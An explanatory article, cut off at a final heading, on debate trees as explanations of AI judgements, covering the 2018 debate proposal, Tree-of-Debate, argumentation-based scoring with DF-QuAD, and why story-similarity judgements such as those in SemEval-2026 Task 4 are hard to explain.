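# Debate trees as explanations of AI judgements

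## What is a debate tree?

A debate tree is a branching set of arguments about a claim. The claim is at the root, and each argument below it supports, attacks or develops the point directly above. People have long built such trees by hand, for example on Kialo, a public debating website. A Kialo discussion opens with a thesis, and every later post replies to exactly one earlier post and is labelled as supporting or attacking it. *GraphNLI* (2022) used 1,560 of these discussions to study how to predict the labels.

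A debate tree written by AI models can explain an AI's judgement, for instance that a claim is false or that one of two stories is closer to a third. The tree sets out the case for and against that judgement for a person to read. The models that write the arguments are the debaters, and each is told to argue for one answer or one side (a single model can play both). The judge is the person or model that reads the arguments and decides between the answers. Some systems add a moderator, a model that picks subtopics, decides whether a branch should continue, or summarises the tree.

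It is still largely unclear whether people find debate trees useful or understand an AI's judgements better after reading one, because few researchers have tested them on their intended readers. Most of the evidence is about similar formats, and it may not apply where debate trees differ from them.

### The lost purse

A small example shows the parts of a debate tree. It comes from *SemEval-2026 Task 4*, where Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues (2026) gave it to the people who labelled their story comparisons. In the example, Anna loses her purse, retraces her steps and cannot find it. Dan finds it and gives it back. The question is which of two other stories is closer to Anna's.

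- Story A: Brian loses a backpack with important documents inside, and after an hour of searching he finds it himself.
- Story B: Alex loses an engagement ring while swimming and searches for hours in vain. Karen, out magnet fishing, pulls up the ring and returns it.

Three items arranged like this form a triple. Anna's story is the anchor, A and B are the candidates, and the judge must pick one candidate as more similar to the anchor. The reference answer is B, because Hatzel and colleagues wanted similarity in the abstract course of events, with little weight on names, objects or settings. Suppose an AI also answers B. A debate tree for that judgement can be as small as four nodes:

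- Claim: B is closer to Anna's story.
  - Supporter: in both stories somebody else finds the lost item and returns it.
  - Attacker: story A also has a lost bag and a search.
    - Reply to the attacker: the kind of object is a surface detail.

The reply counts against the attacker and so, indirectly, in favour of the claim. The tree layout also makes a gap in the argument visible, because the reply addresses the bag but not the search. A fifth node could hold the argument that Alex searches too, so the search favours neither candidate. It would go under the same attacker as the existing reply.

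*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web application that builds debate trees for yes-or-no claims, such as a forecast that Ukraine will join the EU before 2030. A language model writes supporting and attacking arguments, and the application displays them in a tree under the claim, with a strength score for each. Nodes can also be larger than single arguments. In *Tree-of-Debate* (Kargupta, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a system for comparing research papers, each node is a topic. Two models, each representing one paper, debate the topic in a short round, and a moderator decides whether it needs subtopics.

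### The 2018 proposal: one path through the tree

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate to safety research as a way to supervise AI systems during training. People can train an AI by rating its answers, but only while they can tell a good answer from a bad one. To address this, the paper proposed a game in which two AI agents receive a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge then picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, and both improve by playing repeatedly. The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a question to be tested by experiment in each setting.

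They illustrate it with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins. Alice and Bob could have argued about many other points. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a call for research on the human side of the proposal, includes a drawing of part of the remaining tree, with branches on heat, jet lag and cost.

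According to Irving and colleagues, the reason for the right answer is the entire debate tree, including every relevant point and counterpoint. A single debate follows one path through it. The whole tree is far too large to show anyone, but one path can stand in for it if the debaters are strong. A strong debater attacks the weakest point of the opposing case, so if that attack fails, other attacks would probably have failed too. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur cannot evaluate a professional's move but can read the score at the end of a game between two professionals.

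In a scaled-down version of one of their examples, Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are among the first 1,024 whole numbers. To check this directly, a judge would have to test all 1,024. In a debate, Alice also states the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after ten halvings the debate reaches one of the tree's 1,024 tips, a single number that the judge can test.

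Irving and colleagues state the general point as a theorem about idealised debates. Let H be a judge who can make only quick checks (in the technical sense, checks that take polynomial time). A debate of two statements about a question q then comes down to whether

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

is true: is there a statement x for Alice such that, whatever Bob replies as y, the judge sides with Alice? Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". With perfect players and enough turns, this judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Without an opponent to rebut Alice, the same judge gets only as far as NP, a class that most theorists believe to be much smaller.

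The experiment in the 2018 work tested debate without people or language. The judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest and a dishonest debater each committed to a digit and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

Once training is over, the system can simply answer "Bali", and nobody has to read a debate. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the post that announced the proposal, describes debate as a way to get a training signal for complex goals. The human supervisor needs to know which debater deserves the reward. Later slides by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, divide the work in the same way, with the debaters understanding the full tree and the human verifying one path down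 it.

A user who asks why an AI chose story B needs the best reason for that choice, and a debate can end without giving it. In a debate over Anna's purse, the debater for A might bring up the lost bag and the search, and the debate might end after the debater for B replies that the kind of object is a surface detail. A supervisor may have learned enough to pick a winner, but the user has not heard that somebody returned the ring, which is the best reason for choosing B. The ring's return never came up because the debater for A had no reason to raise it.

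Irving and colleagues recognised a related limit, which is that a debate follows one line of evidence while many judgements combine several. They suggest that one debater should summarise how the evidence adds up while the other challenges any part of the summary. They expect this to work perfectly only where the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition. Judging story similarity seems to require combining evidence, since a shared ending has to be weighed against a shared kind of object. That is a reason to show a user more than one path, but it isn't evidence that the user will benefit. The 2018 argument doesn't address that question, because it concerns what a judge can infer from a path that strong players chose.

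Other researchers have since treated the debate itself as the output. Kargupta and colleagues use the finished tree to describe how two papers differ, without picking a winner. Kori, Rago and Toni (2025), in *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers*, explain why a classifier gave an image a certain label by having two agents argue for particular labels. An earlier example from outside AI safety is the dispute tree, which comes from computational argumentation, a field that studies arguments as formal graphs. According to *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020), a dispute tree shows why a formal system accepts or rejects an argument, and often comes with a proof that the tree establishes that status and contains only relevant arguments. These proofs take the arguments and their links as given, so they do not protect against a language model writing a false argument.

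### Transcripts, rationales and chains of thought

A transcript presents a debate as a linear sequence of turns. It can follow one path, as in the 2018 game, or move between several, in which case readers must work out which earlier point each turn answers. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on transcripts of the second kind, made by taking human debates stored as graphs, keeping the text of each argument in order, and deleting the support and attack links. Four models ranked the arguments by strength, and the paper compared their rankings with those of a formula that used the links. On one set of debates, the average agreement was 0.11 with plain instructions and 0.46 with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation.

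So the links hold information that these models did not readily recover from the text. It is hard to say how much, because the formula gave every argument the same starting weight and ranked them by structure alone, while a model reading the text may reasonably have ranked a silly argument lower. The models date from 2024, and the test involved no human readers.

A written rationale is a model's account, in prose, of why its answer is right. It contains objections only if the model includes them, and drawing it as a graph does not add an opponent. *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) had a model build one argument map for each answer, with supports and objections, and derived both a text version and a graph version from that map. Comparing the two versions isolates the effect of layout. A debate tree differs from an ordinary rationale both in layout and in having an opponent committed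 to arguing the other side, so a study that changes both at once cannot show which one mattered.

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes on the way to an answer. Each step continues from the one before, whereas a node in a debate tree may exist only to undermine its parent. Some methods let a model explore several chains at once. One of these, Tree of Thoughts, is easily confused with a debate tree, but its branches are alternative routes to a solution. Sanayei and colleagues point out that these branches still break down into linear sequences of steps. In *Glassbox*, Nowak, Bickov and colleagues (2026) replace the chain with a map of claims and typed links, so readers do not have to find the claims and work out how they relate. They note that the map shows the model's stated reasoning, not its internal computation.

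### What an explanation can do for its reader

A reader of the four-node tree about Anna's purse might enjoy it, come to believe B is right, make a better choice between A and B, or learn how the AI chooses between stories. People call an explanation "good" for any of these reasons, and each needs its own measurement.

Perceived usefulness is how valuable users say an explanation is, not what it helps them do. In an experiment with 204 people, Wang and colleagues found that the two conflicted. On verbal reasoning questions, graphs made people's trust match the AI's correctness more closely, but people found them more demanding and less satisfying than text. On visual questions, graphs made that match worse, but people rated them more engaging and helpful. Satisfaction surveys are therefore a poor substitute for testing people's decisions, though the result does not carry over directly to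 debate trees because the graphs showed a single model's rationale.

When an explanation persuades people, it is easy to think it has improved their judgement. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls this persuasive power plausibility, and an explanation can have it whether or not the AI's answer is correct. The standard for people's decisions is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the AI's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives this as one common definition among several. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how appropriate reliance is measured, distinguishes three main views, one of which counts only cases where the person's own first answer differed from the AI's.

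If an AI is right more often than wrong, anything that makes people agree with it more, including a persuasive explanation, will raise their score for appropriate reliance, even if they get no better at spotting its mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding plain-prose explanations to an AI's advice improved the score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice was not measurably different for right and wrong advice, and people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%).

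Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the judgement. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses an imaginary system to show that an explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful. The system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and decide better as a result, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

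Forward simulation is a test of understanding in which a person predicts the AI's answer on a new case. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), participants studied 16 examples of a model's behaviour and predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then saw explanations and predicted the outputs for the same inputs again, so any improvement could be attributed to the explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a version in which the person predicts an output from the input and its explanation. A debate tree would give away the answer in that version, because the tree's root states it.

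The purse example shows how much these aims can differ. Suppose the AI picked B only because the word "returns" occurs in Anna's story and in B but not in A. The four-node tree would still be pleasant to read and convincing, and it would lead the reader to the correct answer. But suppose the same reader then saw a new triple, in which a stranger "hands back" a lost umbrella in one candidate and the owner of a library book "returns" home without it in the other. Going by the tree, the reader would predict that the AI will choose the umbrella story, but the AI would choose the library book story because it contains the word "returns".

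## How do AI debaters build a tree and reach a verdict from it?

The debate tree in Tree-of-Debate, the system for comparing research papers, ends in a written comparison. Argumentative language models produce a verdict instead. A model writes and scores arguments about a claim, and a fixed formula computes the verdict from the scores.

### Tree-of-Debate: two papers argue

A user of Tree-of-Debate supplies two papers and a topic. In one example from Kargupta and colleagues, the topic is helping students fix their mistakes, and both papers are about AI tutors. One tutor, TreeInstruct, helps students debug code by asking them questions. The other, Bridge, uses expert teachers' decisions to respond to maths mistakes. For each paper, the system creates a persona by telling a language model to argue as the paper's author. The same underlying model also acts as the moderator.

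Before the debate, the system cuts each paper into passages of about three sentences, and each persona retrieves the five that best match the topic. It uses these to write up to three claims about what is new in its paper, with evidence for each. It then reads the other paper's claims and searches its own paper again for passages that bear on them. Kargupta and colleagues chose retrieval because the relevant details can get lost in a whole paper, while an abstract supports only a superficial comparison.

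The moderator reads the claims and evidence from both sides and picks up to three subtopics, each of which becomes a node. At each node, each persona argues that its paper makes the better contribution, responds to the other persona, and then revises its argument in light of the exchange. A persona may also concede.

After each round, the moderator ends the branch only if the arguments have produced nothing new or deeper, no important question remains unanswered and one paper has clearly won. Otherwise the personas prepare again and the moderator picks narrower subtopics, until the tree reaches its maximum depth of three. A clear win helps to end a branch, but the system never adds up the wins to pick the better paper.

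The contest is a way of drawing out reasons. Kargupta and colleagues also tried having the personas argue about whose contribution was more novel, and the arguments became more superficial. They expected a long branch to be a sign that the two papers are similar. Personas for papers with nearly the same idea should argue at length about whose version is better, whereas the persona for a paper with a unique idea should win quickly, because the other has nothing comparable to offer. This is a hypothesis, and the stopping rule may obscure the pattern, because a branch also keeps growing when the debate stalls without a clear winner.

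Finally, the moderator receives the whole tree, including both revised arguments for every node. It then writes a paragraph about what the papers share and, at greater length, how they differ. The experts who evaluated Tree-of-Debate rated these paragraphs, not the trees.

Personas can depart from their papers when they revise their arguments. At the first level of the tutoring example, TreeInstruct's persona defends its adaptive questions and Bridge's defends its use of expert teachers. One level down, both argue for a hybrid of the two methods. Kargupta and colleagues noticed that personas start to propose new methods or future studies deep in the tree, when their papers lack evidence for a detailed claim. They see these proposals as possible leads for research, but in an explanation the proposals would be errors, because a reader who wants to know how two papers differ would read about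 a system that neither describes.

Tree-of-Debate could be applied to the story about Anna's purse by turning the two candidate stories into personas. The reader would get a comparison of the stories, but somebody would still have to choose between them.

### Argumentative language models: a formula decides

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, leave that choice to a formula. They ask a language model for one short argument for a claim, then one against it. The model can decline if it has no convincing argument. To add a level, the system treats each argument as a claim and repeats both requests. The method does not require separate debaters to exchange arguments.

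The model then scores the arguments one at a time. Each scoring prompt includes an argument and its parent but not the rest of the tree, and the model gives a percentage for its confidence that the argument makes a compelling case for or against the parent. The missing context could be a problem in the Anna's purse example, where the reply "the kind of object is a surface detail" is good only if the question is about the abstract course of events.

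The scored tree is a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF. A QBAF has four parts:

- a finite set of arguments, which includes the claim
- an attack relation, which lists the pairs (a, b) where a attacks b
- a support relation, which lists the pairs where a supports b, and shares no pair with the attack relation
- a base score from 0 to 1 for each argument, which is its strength before its supporters and attackers count

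QBAFs can have other shapes, but Freedman and colleagues use only trees, in which exactly one path leads from each argument to the claim.

An argument's final strength takes its supporters and attackers into account. Freedman and colleagues compute it with a rule called DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". The calculation starts at the tips of the tree, where arguments have nothing below them and keep their base scores, and works up to the claim. At each argument, the rule first combines the final strengths v₁, …, vₙ of the attackers into a single number, vₐ:

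1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ)

It combines the supporters in the same way to get vₛ. A side with no arguments gets 0. The rule then adjusts the argument's base score, v₀:

- If vₐ ≥ vₛ, the final strength is v₀ − v₀(vₐ − vₛ).
- If vₐ < vₛ, the final strength is v₀ + (1 − v₀)(vₛ − vₐ).

For example, if the supporters are ahead by 0.4, the argument's strength moves 40% of the way from its base score to 1. If the attackers are ahead by 0.4, it moves 40% of the way from the base score to 0. The system accepts the claim if its final strength is above 0.5.

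### The lost purse in numbers

The claim in the purse tree is that story B is closer to Anna's. Suppose the claim starts at 0.5, and the model assigns 0.7 to the supporter (somebody else returns the lost item), 0.6 to the attacker (story A also has a lost bag and a search) and 0.5 to the reply (the kind of object is a surface detail).

1. The reply has nothing below it, so it stays at 0.5.
2. The attacker falls to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.
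3. The claim rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.30) = 0.70, so the verdict is B.

Without the reply, the attacker would keep its 0.6 and the claim would reach only 0.55.

A user who disagrees with a score can change it. For example, someone who thinks it hardly matters who finds the lost item could lower the supporter's score to 0.2. The attacker's score, 0.30, is then higher by 0.1, so the claim's score drops to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 and the verdict changes to A. Freedman and colleagues call this contesting the output. In one of their examples, the system had rejected a true claim because an attacker with fallacious reasoning had a score of 0.9. Lowering that score to 0.5 corrected the verdict.

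They also prove that, under DF-QuAD, raising the base score of an argument on the claim's side cannot lower the claim's final strength, and raising that of an opposing argument cannot increase it. An argument is on the claim's side if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, like the reply in the purse tree, which is two attacks away from the claim.

However, the formula counts a repeated argument as a new one. Suppose the model adds a second supporter, also at 0.7, that only rewords the point about the returned item. The two supporters combine to 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91, which raises the claim from 0.70 to about 0.81.

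DF-QuAD is one of several possible rules. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) describes both DF-QuAD and quadratic energy, which adds up the strengths on each side before adjusting the base score. On the purse tree, quadratic energy also favours B, but with a final strength of 0.52 instead of 0.70. Because the final strength depends on the rule, it is not the probability that B is right.

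The two rules can even give different verdicts for the same arguments and scores. Take a claim that starts at 0.5 and has two supporters at 0.5 and one attacker at 0.8. DF-QuAD combines the supporters' scores into 0.75, which is less than 0.8, so it rejects the claim. Quadratic energy adds them up to 1.0, so it accepts the claim. A similarity judgement can easily take this form, with two modest resemblances on one side and a strong one on the other.

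### Where the claim starts

If the claim starts at 0.5, its verdict depends only on the arguments below it. Freedman and colleagues also tried starting the claim at the model's own confidence that it was true, which was usually more accurate. On a set of claims designed to catch common misconceptions, GPT-4o mini's three-node trees gave the right verdict 74% of the time when the claim started at 0.5 and 81% when it started at the model's confidence. When asked directly, the model was right 78% of the time.

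The gain in accuracy makes the verdict harder to explain. In one example, the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain has a supporting argument with strength 0.85 and an attacking argument with strength 0.70, and its final strength is 0.75. If the claim had started at a neutral 0.5, these arguments would have raised it to only 0.575. It must have started at about 0.71, so most of its margin above 0.5 came from a confidence estimate that no argument supports.

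A high starting score also limits what a user can contest by changing the arguments. If the claim about Anna's purse started at 0.9, a user could reduce its only supporter to 0 and the verdict would still be B, at 0.63. Freedman and colleagues regard their trees as faithful explanations because the formula computes the verdict from them, but the formula can't show why the model chose a particular score.

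Computing the verdict does not necessarily help newer models. Han and colleagues asked recent models to predict the outcomes of debates and discussions in six datasets, such as which side had won. A language model answering directly was right 74.4% of the time. The method of Freedman and colleagues scored 65.7% with one level of arguments and 64.6% with two.

Han and colleagues then designed their own version, in which the model writes arguments from the perspective of each speaker in the debate. It was right 78.4% of the time. But it took the claim's starting score from a separate decision model that was right 77.0% of the time by itself, so the arguments added only 1.4 percentage points.

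### Better scores: contests, training and reusable trees

A model that scores arguments one at a time never has to say which of two is stronger. Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *ART* (short for "Adaptive Reasoning Trees"), address this with contests. A judge model compares each supporter of a claim with each attacker and picks the stronger one, or declares a tie. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for rating competitors from their wins and losses, then gives each argument a rating θ such that

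probability that a beats b = θₐ / (θₐ + θ_b)

The ratings of all the arguments under one parent add up to 1. The main version of ART averages each argument's rating with its base score and then applies DF-QuAD.

The purse tree has only one supporter and one attacker, so a single contest settles their ratings. If the supporter wins, it gets a rating of 1 and the attacker 0. Averaging gives the supporter 0.85 and the attacker 0.30, which the reply halves to 0.15, and the claim ends at 0.85. If the attacker wins, averaging gives the supporter 0.35 and the attacker 0.80, which the reply halves to 0.40. The claim then ends at 0.475, and the verdict is A. In a small tree, one close decision by the judge model can therefore determine the verdict. With more arguments on each side, there would be more contests and each would matter less.

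ART was more accurate than Freedman and colleagues' method in most of Wadhwa and colleagues' comparisons. But with Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model they tested, direct answers were more accurate than ART's on all three datasets, by 2 to 7 percentage points.

Another approach is to train models for the task. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) use the error in the final verdict to adjust the model that scores the arguments. They also reward the model that writes the arguments when these lead to the right verdict. The system has a third verdict, "uncertain", for claims whose final strength is near the middle, which would suit close similarity judgements. If "uncertain" covered strengths between 0.4 and 0.6, it would include the purse tree without its reply, which scores 0.55. The reward depends on the claim's final strength and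 the correct label, so it doesn't directly encourage arguments that people find clear.

In all of these systems, a user's correction applies only to the tree where it was made. Someone who lowers a score in the purse tree would have to lower it again in a tree about a lost umbrella. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) avoid this in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* by building one general tree for each option. They tested this on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model reads clinical guidelines, writes arguments for and against each treatment, and states which patients each argument applies to. For a particular patient, the system removes the arguments that don't apply and computes a strength for each treatment from the rest. If a doctor corrects an argument in a general tree, the correction applies to every later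 patient the argument covers.

### How much is there to read?

The size of a tree depends on its depth and its breadth. If every argument above the lowest level has b supporters and b attackers, a tree of depth d has

1 + 2b + (2b)² + … + (2b)ᵈ

nodes, including the claim. Small changes in the settings make a large difference to what a person must read:

| Arguments below each node | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
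|---|---|---|---|
| 1 supporter, 1 attacker | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| 2 supporters, 2 attackers | 5 | 21 | 85 |
| 3 supporters, 3 attackers | 7 | 43 | 259 |

Tree-of-Debate can grow just as quickly. With three subtopics per node and three levels below the root, it can hold 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 debates. Each debate has two revised arguments, so a reader who skips the earlier stages could still have 78 arguments to read. Han and colleagues slow the growth by letting each speaker's agent add only two arguments at each level after the first. The agent picks where they fit best. With four speakers, a tree has 5 nodes in total at a depth of one, 13 at a depth of two and 21 at a depth of three.

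So far, deeper trees have barely improved accuracy. In Han and colleagues' system, adding a second level of arguments raised it by 0.09 percentage points. In ART, extra depth lowered accuracy. On one set of general-knowledge claims, Llama 3.3 70B scored 75.4% with two supporters and two attackers at a single level, but 58.2% with one of each at two levels.

Besides improving accuracy, adding a level can help explain the verdict. The verdict on Anna's purse is B with or without the reply, but a reader needs the reply to learn why the lost bag in story A counts for so little.

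*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) offers more direct evidence about what depth adds to a tree's content. It describes a system that looks for weaknesses a research paper does not acknowledge. Five AI skeptics work separately, one each on scope, methodology, theory, reproducibility and fairness. Each raises a concern and quotes evidence from the paper. An advocate for the paper replies, and the skeptic revises or withdraws the concern. A moderator then rules on the concern and can add up to two narrower ones beneath it. Finally, a model acting as a review panel checks the surviving concerns and corrects their categories and severity.

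The test used 100 papers with weaknesses that reviewers or later papers had already pointed out. In a version without the panel, adding one level of narrower concerns raised the share of known weaknesses that appeared among the system's top ten concerns from 14.9% to 34.0%. A second level, tested in the full system, raised it only from 36.1% to 37.4%. The second level also lowered precision, the share of the system's concerns that matched a known weakness, from 40.3% to 22.1%, and raised the average number of added branches per paper from 5.2 to 14.8. The system therefore stops at one level below the root.

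*Tree-of-Concerns* attributes the drop in precision to agents splitting already specific concerns into narrow or overlapping ones. However, the researchers judged 67 of 100 sampled unmatched concerns from the one-level system to be real or plausible weaknesses that were either more specific than the known ones or previously unrecorded. Even when overlapping concerns are true, they take time to read, and in a tree scored with DF-QuAD they would also count as extra evidence.

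## Why are similarity judgements hard to explain?

When people disagree about which of two stories is closer to a third, they often agree about what happens in all three but not about which resemblances matter. A debate tree can include an argument for each resemblance, and a formula such as DF-QuAD can combine the arguments' scores, but those scores depend on what the person or model assigning them treats as important.

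### Alike in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that "A is similar to B" is incomplete in the same way as "A is to the left". A speaker has to add in what respect A and B are similar, just as they would have to add what A is to the left of. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993), a response to Goodman, gives the example of Mary saying that John is similar to Bill. A listener may have no idea what she means until she adds that both men are keen chess players.

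Goodman considered several ways of defining similarity by shared properties. If sharing one property is enough, everything is similar to everything else, and if two things must share every property, nothing is similar to anything else. Counting shared properties doesn't help either, at least if membership of any group counts as a property. Among three objects, any two belong together to exactly two groups, the pair and the full set. With n objects, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² groups, so no pair is more similar than any other.

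Goodman argued that even if we count only the important properties when judging similarity, which properties are important depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the suitcases, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about who owns them and where they are going.

Saying how two stories are similar removes the ambiguity, but it also makes the word "similar" redundant. "The stories are similar in that a stranger returns a lost item" just means that a stranger returns a lost item in both. A reader can check that against the stories and still wonder why it should matter more than the other things they share. A debate tree needs a separate node to answer that question.

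Medin and colleagues took Goodman's criticism seriously but still thought similarity was useful. They argued that people settle on respects in systematic ways while they compare things. For example, people judged a raccoon and a snake to be much more alike when the context was pets than when no context was given. Age and expertise also affect which respects people use. A typical five-year-old says a cloud is like a sponge because both are round and fluffy, whereas a typical adult says both hold water and release it later. An explanation could therefore be true but fail to convince a reader who compares the things in a different respect.

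### How weights reverse a judgement

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, turned these ideas into a formula. It treats each object as a set of features. If a has the features A and b has the features B, their similarity is

s(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

A ∩ B is the set of features that a and b share, A − B the set that only a has, and B − A the set that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights of zero or more. Shared features increase similarity and distinctive features reduce it. Tversky noted that the formula describes a family of similarity scales, because each choice of weights gives a different scale.

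Suppose the anchor is a story about a girl who finds a wounded fox, hides it from her father and later sets it free. There are two candidates:

- Owl story: a boy finds a wounded owl, hides it from his mother and sets it free. He then steals a boat, crosses the sea and joins a pirate crew.
- Deer story: a girl finds a wounded deer and later sets it free.

Say that the anchor has three features: a child finds a wounded animal, keeps it secret and releases it. The owl story shares all three and adds three more. The deer story shares two, lacks the secret and adds nothing. If each feature counts as 1 unless stated otherwise, the scores are:

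| Weights | Owl story | Deer story | Closer to the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only shared features count (θ = 1, α = β = 0) | 3 | 2 | Owl |
| Differences count equally (θ = α = β = 1) | 3 − 0 − 3 = 0 | 2 − 1 − 0 = 1 | Deer |
| Differences count equally, and the secret counts as 4 | 6 − 0 − 3 = 3 | 2 − 4 − 0 = −2 | Owl |

The verdict changes twice although the stories stay the same. A debate tree could show why. It might contain a supporting argument for the owl story, based on the secret, and an attacking argument, based on the pirates. A reader who preferred the deer story could then see which score to dispute.

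Tversky's experiments suggest that people weigh features differently depending on the question. In one, two groups of 35 students chose the country most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% picked Sweden and 36% picked Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14% picked Sweden and 60% picked Hungary. Tversky's explanation is that including Norway leads people to group the Scandinavian countries together, which leaves Austria with Hungary. The average shift across 20 such sets of countries was smaller, at 9 percentage points. Still, an explanation of why one candidate won may need to mention the other candidates.

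Similarity judgements also depend on how the question is worded. When 30 people chose which of two pairs of countries was more similar, 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. When another 30 chose the pair that was more different, 70% also chose the two Germanys. Tversky argued that people pay more attention to shared features when they judge similarity and to distinctive features when they judge difference. The participants knew the Germanys better, so they could think of more features of both kinds. A tree that explains why story B is closer may therefore be a poor explanation of why story A is further away.

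However, the features that people can name predict a group's average similarity judgements well. Tversky had 48 people rate how similar various vehicles were, and a separate group of 40 list the features of each vehicle. A version of the formula that took account of how many people had listed each feature produced scores that correlated with the ratings at 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. It is less certain that the features people name explain a single judgement. Tversky warned that people may often mention a feature because it is easy to name, even if it has little effect on how similar they find two things.

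### Three aspects with no fixed weights

SemEval-2026 Task 4, the source of the lost-purse example, gave people a list of respects but no weights. The task was a competition for AI systems, with human judgements as the answer key. The SemEval website describes three aspects of story similarity:

- abstract theme: the story's ideas and motives
- course of action: the sequence of central events and turning points
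- outcomes: the story's results

Hatzel and colleagues deliberately let the annotators who labelled the triples decide how much each aspect should count. They wanted a definition that was compatible with narrative theory but also matched intuition.

The stories were plot summaries from Wikipedia, each four to eight sentences long. To make the triples hard, Hatzel and colleagues used a model of story similarity to find two candidates both fairly close to the anchor, and kept only the triples on which two commercial language models disagreed. In a pilot without that last step, language models had generally done very well. The results below therefore apply to difficult comparisons, and people would probably agree more often on ordinary ones.

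At least two of the twelve annotators judged each triple. Pairs of annotators agreed on 831 of 1,237 triples, or 67%, compared with about half expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.33. A third annotator settled 208 of the disputed triples, bringing the final dataset to 1,039. Two competing teams later had people relabel small samples and found similar alphas of 0.313 and 0.32, so the low agreement was not specific to the original annotators.

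The annotators also ticked the aspects that had contributed significantly to each decision. They agreed even less about these:

| Aspect | How often annotators ticked it | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract theme | 98.6% | 0.05 |
| Course of action | 69.5% | 0.07 |
| Outcomes | 42.4% | 0.11 |

The figure for theme is hard to interpret, because alpha can be very low when almost everyone gives the same answer. People ticked the theme box 98.6% of the time, so we can also learn little from it about why they preferred one story to another. The other two figures are better evidence that people who make the same kind of judgement can give different reasons for it.

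Some influences on a similarity judgement would never appear among the reasons people give for it. Annotators chose the story that came first about 58% of the time, although the order was unrelated to the content. Hatzel and colleagues shuffled the order again before releasing the data. In their guidelines, *Narrative Similarity*, Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues told annotators that the similarity between the two candidates was irrelevant, but Tversky's results with Austria suggest that people may find it hard to judge one candidate without being influenced by the other.

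Hatzel and colleagues estimated the annotators' accuracy by assuming that each triple has one true answer, that all triples are equally hard and that all annotators are equally good. On those assumptions, a single annotator is right 78% of the time. Two annotators are then both right in about 61% of cases (0.78²) and both wrong in about 5% (0.22²), so when they agree, they are right about 92% of the time. Triples that needed a third annotator are less reliable, and Hatzel and colleagues put the accuracy of the whole dataset at 89% at most.

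The best system in the competition, COGNAC, matched the labels on 78% of the 400 test triples. It takes a majority vote among several answers from a language model, and considers the three aspects separately when the vote is close. Hatzel and colleagues regard it as roughly level with a single annotator. However, the two 78% figures are slightly different measures, because the annotators' figure is for agreement with a hypothetical true answer and COGNAC's is for agreement with labels that are sometimes wrong.

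AI systems were less accurate on triples that people disagreed about. Across all the systems, average accuracy was 60% on triples that had needed a third annotator and 68% on the others. When Hatzel and colleagues re-examined some of the triples that most systems got wrong, they found ambiguity but no clear labelling errors. In one, the anchor story is about a guide in Borneo who escapes from captivity and rescues a tourist. It is compared with a story about a hero who enters Hell to lift a witch's curse and one about ivory hunters. The Hell story is labelled as more similar, but only eight systems agreed. A debater could defend the label by pointing out that both heroes try to save people from a terrible situation. An opponent could agree but ask why this similarity should matter so much.

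*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), which compared stories by people and AI models, reports the same problem with its story triples. Some categories were more ambiguous and subjective than others, which made their labels less reliable.

### Disagreement as part of the answer

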